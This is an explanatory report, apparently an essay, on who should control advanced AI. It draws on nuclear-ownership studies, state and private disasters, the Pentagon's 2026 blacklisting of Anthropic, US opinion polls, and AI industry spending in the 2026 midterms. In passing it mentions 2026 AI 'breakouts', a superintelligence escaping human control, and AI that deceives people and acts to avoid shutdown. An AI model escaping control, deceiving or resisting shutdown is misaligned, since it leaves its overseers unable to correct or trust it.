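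Hausman thinks the new owners were careful because shutdowns were expensive. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales each day it is idle. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. This explanation depends on a regulator that will shut down an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant that was about to close anyway. She also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller events that are probably correlated with it.

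Most of the companies that sold reactors were already private, so the sales aren't a comparison of state and private ownership either. They can look like one because the sellers were called public utilities, but *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that the term describes the service a company provides, not who owns it. The sales moved reactors to owners with a stronger profit motive, while the safety regulator stayed the same.

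Benson's study measures the reliability of reactors around the world, not their safety. From 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 91% of the time, Chinese state-owned reactors 89%, and those of France's state-controlled utility 75%. Market reforms coincided with large improvements in the United States and Canada but little or no improvement elsewhere. The effect of an owner's incentives seems to depend heavily on the country.

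### Policing a state laboratory

A government that built superintelligence itself would still need someone to enforce safety rules, and regulators find other parts of government hard to control. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) explains why. A company can often pass the cost of following a rule on to its customers, while a public agency has to ask politicians for the money. Fining an agency takes money from the same taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect. No regulator can threaten to close an essential service, and an agency that loses in court can ask its political allies to change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, won an exemption from Congress this way for a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act.

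The data fit this theory. Konisky and Teodoro compared the records of more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities, some public and some private. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. Regulators were also 20% less likely to fine public violators than private ones. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private utilities.

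These differences are modest and concern ordinary pollution, and some public facilities may be harder to run because they serve places that companies avoid. Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. Still, a state AI laboratory would have more powerful political allies than any waterworks, especially if the military depended on it.

Privately owned industries can still have weak regulators. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that relationships and routines inside nuclear regulators can weaken their oversight, and estimated that the weaker oversight was worth about $1.2 billion a year to the industry.

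### Five disasters

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials attributed the deaths to infected meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, blamed a filter that workers had removed and not replaced, but no official inquiry has confirmed this.

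The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for American bombs from 1944 to 1987. The government owned it and hired companies to run it. The companies poured contaminated liquid into the ground, and officials believe that more than a third of the site's 177 underground waste tanks have leaked. In 1949 Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment that the public didn't learn about until 1986. In 1991 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment blamed contamination across the whole weapons complex on the urgency of production, neglect of health and the environment, and decades of secrecy without independent oversight.

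NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold and that the decision to launch was flawed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the booster, had advised against launching. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and the senior NASA managers who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. NASA was trying to keep to an ambitious schedule, even though it had no profits at stake.

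The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission found that the cement sealing BP's well had failed and that the crew had misread a test that should have revealed the failure. Many choices by BP and its contractors had saved time but added risk. The regulator was also at fault, since it collected revenue from the drilling it was supposed to police.

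BP could afford to pay for the damage and eventually paid about $65 billion, so liability doesn't always make a company careful even when the company is rich enough to pay. (A $75 million legal cap on some kinds of damages, which BP later waived, may have weakened the threat.)

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had rushed to compete with a new Airbus model, made faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and withheld information about the software. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on its behalf. Of the five cases, this one most resembles the AI race, because Boeing faced a commercial rival and a deadline and largely checked its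 own work.

The inquiries into these five disasters show that organisations without shareholders also take risks to meet deadlines, and that oversight was weak or missing under both state and private ownership. Five well-known disasters can't show which kind of owner is safer, because that would require a count of all the laboratories, rigs and aircraft that never had an accident.

State and private disasters differed most clearly in how long the truth took to come out. Investigators explained the Boeing and BP disasters within about two years, while the Soviet government hid the cause at Sverdlovsk for 13 years and the American government hid the 1949 Hanford release for 37. Secrecy seems to matter more than ownership, because the shuttle program was a public, civilian state project, and the commission on the Challenger disaster reported within five months. A state project to build superintelligence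 before a foreign rival would probably be run more in secret, like Hanford, than in public, like the shuttle program.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can put heavy pressure on a developer without owning it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

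The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage, which the government had never publicly used against an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The government says it acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, and that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and gave it no chance to respond first.

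Two courts have reached opposite results:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which covers contracts for military information systems. She found that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.
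- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This law could extend the ban to civilian agencies. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

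Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the courts disagree about whether the government was retaliating. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon had a legitimate worry, which Hart and colleagues would recognise, that an army can't stop to renegotiate with a supplier in the middle of a battle. But it could have addressed this by cancelling the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by also stopping defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

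People who fear that states will abuse AI can learn from this that private ownership made a refusal possible, since the managers of a state laboratory would have had to obey or resign. But it also made the refusal very expensive, and other developers will have noticed.

### How far AI resembles these technologies

Reactors and airliners became safer partly because people could learn from small failures. A reactor design stays much the same for decades, so this year's malfunctions are a good guide to next year's risks. AI developers replace their best models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor couldn't. The breakouts of 2026 are useful warnings, but they came from systems much weaker than superintelligence.

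The harm from the older technologies also had limits. The accidents at state-owned Chernobyl and privately owned Fukushima each forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but other countries could change their rules afterward. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might not get another chance, whether a state or a company had owned it.

Hausman's result would apply to AI only if an unsafe model reliably cost its developer a lot of money. Reactor owners lose sales because inspectors can keep a plant closed until they are satisfied that it is safe. California and New York can fine a developer, but neither licenses models or has inspectors with similar power to keep one off the market. A developer can also be in much more of a hurry than a power company, which sells the same electricity whether or not a rival's reactor starts up first.

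Americans let private companies run nuclear reactors but not own nuclear weapons, and Hart and colleagues' argument about nuclear stockpiles offers a way to decide which of the two superintelligence more closely resembles. They want the state to keep the weapons because a private owner could withhold them in an emergency or threaten to use them, and the government might have no way to respond. A power company doesn't have that leverage because the grid has other suppliers. A general with access to the weapons could make the same threats, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it might have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting.

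By this test, today's AI is closer to a reactor. The Pentagon is removing Claude from its systems, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Superintelligence would be closer to a weapon if one company had it and nobody else could match it, as in the situation Cotra describes. The government would then need to secure control before the company reached that point, because it might not be able to afterwards.

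## What the public and experts say they want

A government that took control of AI developers, or stopped them, would need voters to support or at least tolerate it. Most Americans want development to slow down and don't trust the companies to manage it alone. They agree much less on who should be in charge, and few polls cover superintelligence specifically.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on AI in general, all of random samples of American adults. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers available. In a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which had no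 middle answer, 42% called AI good for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Roser leaves out polls that use online panels anyone can join, because such panels can give badly biased results. Several of the polls with the most useful questions about control use them, so their exact percentages deserve less confidence.

### Speed and survival

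In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February but let people answer "not sure". Its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% did and 63% still answered "too quickly". The "too fast" majority therefore doesn't seem to come from people guessing.

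Answers about human extinction vary far more with the wording:

- In September, 73% of 1,202 adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 17% thought it almost certain, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports.
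- In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of extinction.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it and still consider it unlikely. The 73% figure shows that most Americans take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it to happen. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

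### Who should be in charge

Most people don't trust AI companies to police themselves. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. A December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether companies would "adequately prioritize safety". 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted them to do so, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

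The largest survey on this subject comes from a developer. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 about whom they trusted to make decisions on how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
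| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic had no obvious reason to want companies to rank last, so its sponsorship is less worrying than usual. But the government led companies by only five points, and other polls also show little faith in officials. In a poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

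People who distrust both the government and AI companies can still prefer one to the other. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say when the two disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. This is probably the best single question on public or private control, since it asks people to choose between two flawed institutions but lets them decline. When Verasight asked more specifically whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

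A poll's list of answers can also mislead by splitting one side's support. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 61% wanted some part of government to oversee AI. Because they were divided among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), the tech industry itself was the most popular single choice, with 28%.

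Independent checks on private companies are far more popular than giving either the companies or the government full control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, and 81% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Neither Verasight question had a "not sure" option, which probably inflates both figures. A Pew researcher told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when it is offered. Even if a fifth of the supporters had chosen it, clear majorities would still have backed both measures.

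### Public ownership

Pollsters have asked about giving the public a share of AI companies, but rarely about having the government run them. Verasight asked people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told a random half of respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

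That is a lot of support for a drastic measure, but the question left out the board seats and blocking powers in Sanders's plan. People may have supported a share of the profits without wanting officials to decide what the companies build. The question also had no "not sure" option and included no arguments against the idea, such as the risk to pension funds that own technology shares.

The poll question closest to nationalisation was put to Democratic voters, in a poll commissioned by a supporter of public ownership. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more of them supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. The poll does not measure the views of Republicans or independents. Support for a full takeover could easily be lower than support for the stock transfer, because only 20% of Americans trust the federal government to make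 decisions about AI.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

In a September Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports. But the proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, so someone who only wanted the regulator might well have supported the whole proposal.

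Fewer people support stopping AI development when they can choose a milder option. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most respondents thought America needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China slows down too.

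Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has the most detailed questions about superintelligence itself. Respondents were first given a description of "Superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it, and about another third would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. When asked who should decide, people put international scientific organisations first and technology companies fourth.

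The description may have pushed people towards caution by stating that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. But it also gave the case for building superhuman AI, and between 53% and 67% of people thought each listed benefit was a good reason to go ahead.

Opinions on this subject are not yet firm. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, so at least a third supported both. They may want a pause first and regulated development later, or they may agree with anything that sounds careful.

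Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone already worried about such behaviour would tend to score well. By contrast, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, though a national sample of 2,000 includes few such workers.

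### What AI researchers say

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% when asked the chance that this would happen because humans failed to control AI. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so experts' answers evidently depend on wording too.

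These researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted safety research to have higher priority. Their estimates are three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then, so their views may have changed.

Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024. More than half had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and more than half had as little confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The public gave similar answers. The two groups differed far more on AI's benefits, with 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expecting it to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds wide gaps between experts and the public on jobs, the economy and healthcare.

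Some prominent researchers want much more than regulation. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Their expertise makes this position worth taking seriously, but a petition doesn't measure how many researchers disagree.

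### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's current effect on society negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed. Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford HAI reports that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

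Public control might therefore win support more easily in Southeast Asia than in the United States, where the leading developers are. But these surveys are mostly about AI in general, which for many people means chatbots and translation apps, so the results are weak evidence of whether people in Jakarta consent to the risks of an American company's superintelligence.

### Why AI mattered to voters but decided few races

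In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). But Transformer, which covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues.

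Voters in the exit poll could rate AI as a major factor along with prices, corruption and several other issues, but the New York Times and Siena made people pick one issue.

An issue also changes an election result only if it gives people a reason to vote differently. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. More than half therefore favored neither party on AI, so even people who cared a great deal about it might have had no reason to switch. Cato notes that voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat, but many of them may have been Democrats already.

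This may also explain why only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their top two issues, even though 27% thought extinction was likely. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Voters could act on data centres through local measures. They went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states, about half of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Some of the measures banned data centres or imposed a moratorium, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

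But these votes are poor evidence of what people think about superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and the reasons they gave included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), as Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports. Someone could be eager for superintelligence and still not want to pay for its electricity. A local ban may also just move the computers, since a developer can train the same model in another county or country.

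About three-quarters of likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 people before the election. The question was about an imaginary candidate, and voters would find it much harder to reject a real one whose opponent belongs to a party they dislike.

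## Who has spent money on AI politics, and on what

Super PACs funded by AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates in 2026. Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation from Congress and Public First wants stricter rules, but both get much of their money from people who have grown rich from AI.

### What the public gets to see

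American law gives companies and rich individuals several ways to put money into politics, with different disclosure rules:

| Channel | What the money can buy | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | People who argue for or against laws and rules | Spending each quarter, the bills discussed and the agencies contacted |
| Super PAC | Unlimited advertising for or against candidates | Who gave, how much, and which candidates the money helped or hurt |
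| Non-profit "social welfare" group, known as a 501(c)(4) | Advertising about issues, lobbying and some election work | Usually nothing about the donors |
| Gift to an official's cause | An inauguration, for example, or a new building | Donors to an inauguration, but not necessarily to other causes |

Most of a super PAC's election advertising counts as independent expenditure, which means spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. An advertisement that only praises AI or asks Congress for a new law doesn't count.

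Each channel has gaps in disclosure. In a lobbying report, a company names a bill but needn't say whether it wanted the bill to pass. A super PAC can take money from a non-profit and list only the non-profit as the donor. The Brennan Center, which studies campaign finance, calculates that non-profits and shell companies that hide their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the previous record.

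Gifts to officials' causes became more important after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. He dropped the custom of limiting inaugural donations, and the AI industry was among the interests that gave millions, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. That was almost a quarter of what the PAC raised in the second half of the year (Schouten, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, 2026). Trump can't run for president again, so a gift like this is at least partly meant to earn goodwill. Brockman said he was supporting policies that "advance American innovation".

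### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly lobbied in Washington a few years ago. Their federal filings for 2026 show steady growth, in millions of dollars:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 3.7 |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter but used a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

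The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, though much of that goes to subjects other than AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to count only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from it in 2025.

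Anthropic's list of subjects included export controls and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's list included oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers might need that protection to coordinate on safety, but companies can also use shared information to avoid competing. The filing doesn't show which purpose OpenAI had in mind.

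### Leading the Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with about $100 million. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also contributed.

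The founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method: build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and give money to friends and possible friends in both parties. The threat can influence even politicians who are never targeted, because they know the money is there. Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*.

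Leading the Future has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, which lets it make opposite appeals to different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that it praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA" and promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior", slogans that have nothing to do with AI.

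The network mainly aims to preempt state AI laws with a single federal law. Its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for this in November 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The non-profit doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future* (2026).

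### Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First as a counterweight. It seeks support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers. It too has a super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's $40 million is seven times what it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

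Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit couldn't be spent on elections, Sledge reports. But between April and June the same non-profit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That money could have come from other donors, most of whom outsiders can't identify. Still, the condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

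### Other spenders

Meta set up its own committees in 2025 and focused on state politics. It promised "tens of millions" of dollars to the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates friendly to AI, and created a second committee for California. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas. State campaigns are cheaper than federal ones, and the states have passed most of America's AI laws, so a dollar may well have more influence there.

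Guardrails Alliance joined the groups spending on AI politics in June 2026. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic organisers support it, and it tries to make AI companies' money embarrassing for the candidates who benefit from it. It had less than $400,000 in the bank that summer but later spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, and more than $1 million against other candidates. On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, supported several Republican candidates for the Senate.

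Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, was by far the biggest spender with an interest in AI. He spent more than $445 million on the midterms, including $205 million on a losing Senate candidate in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. That is about six times what all the AI-focused super PACs reported spending on federal candidates. Not all of it should count as AI money, because Musk has many other reasons to care who governs, from rocket contracts to taxes. But leaving it out understates the political power of AI developers' owners.

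The same problem arises with other donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans. The two donors also invest in cryptocurrency, which had its own super PACs.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for AI election money differ by a factor of more than two because they include different things. For example, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the tracker Tech Influence Watch, while Gage uses one run by the publication Transformer.

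| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures in federal races by AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $117 million | Everything the two main networks put into the midterms: $63 million by Public First and $54 million by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
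| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors, whether or not the groups had spent them | Campaign Legal Center |

Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Transformer chooses which committees to follow and takes their figures from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to its *About This Tracker*. Its list is broader than the two networks, since it includes Guardrails Alliance, but the tracker measures only one kind of spending.

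Leading the Future's $54 million is therefore about twice its side's total in the tracker. Some of the difference is spending on state races, which doesn't appear in federal totals for House and Senate candidates. The network sent $3 million to a Florida committee that works on state politics, and spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governor's race there. Build American AI's $10 million campaign doesn't appear in the federal totals either, if its advertisements didn't ask people to vote for or against anyone. Spending on staff, polling and consultants would also add to the difference.

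Leading the Future's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million by about the middle of 2026, according to federal filings reported by Citation Needed, the newsletter behind Tech Influence Watch. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. If it raised little in between, it spent about $55 million, which is close to the $54 million figure.

The network's claims about fundraising are less reliable. It announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That is almost double what the super PACs' filings showed. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as money committed, and donors can withdraw commitments. Some of the money may also have gone to the non-profit rather than the super PACs.

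The $72.3 million is the best measure of pressure on federal candidates, because anyone can check it against official records. It is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The $117 million is probably closer to the two networks' total spending, but it relies partly on figures they chose to report.

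### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June 2026 Democratic primary effectively decided the seat.

Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in his favour range from $12 million to $19 million, mostly because some count only Public First and others include its allies. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts the total at more than $18 million, with roughly $12 million from Public First's network and the rest from other super PACs. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) gives $19 million for all the groups supporting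 Bores. NDTV Profit and Stan both credit Public First alone with $15 million. The difference between the $12 million and $15 million figures for Public First is harder to explain, although Politico published its figure only days after the vote, before the groups had filed all their reports.

On any of these figures, Bores's supporters spent well over his opponents' $8 million, but he came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. It would be hard to show that either side's AI money decided the result.

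Leading the Future also gained little from its victory. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. On election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as a strategist, thought it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

But the attack was partly meant to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that one network was signaling that politicians who regulate AI without the industry's input will become targets, and the other that they can count on help. The second signal may have been stronger, since Public First and its allies showed that they could outspend the attackers.

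Leading the Future also lost some of its donors over the fight. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

### Darline Graham and the general election

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

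The main exception was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, so she should have been a fairly safe choice. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

Reports of how much AI money supported Graham also vary:

- Gage found $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker.
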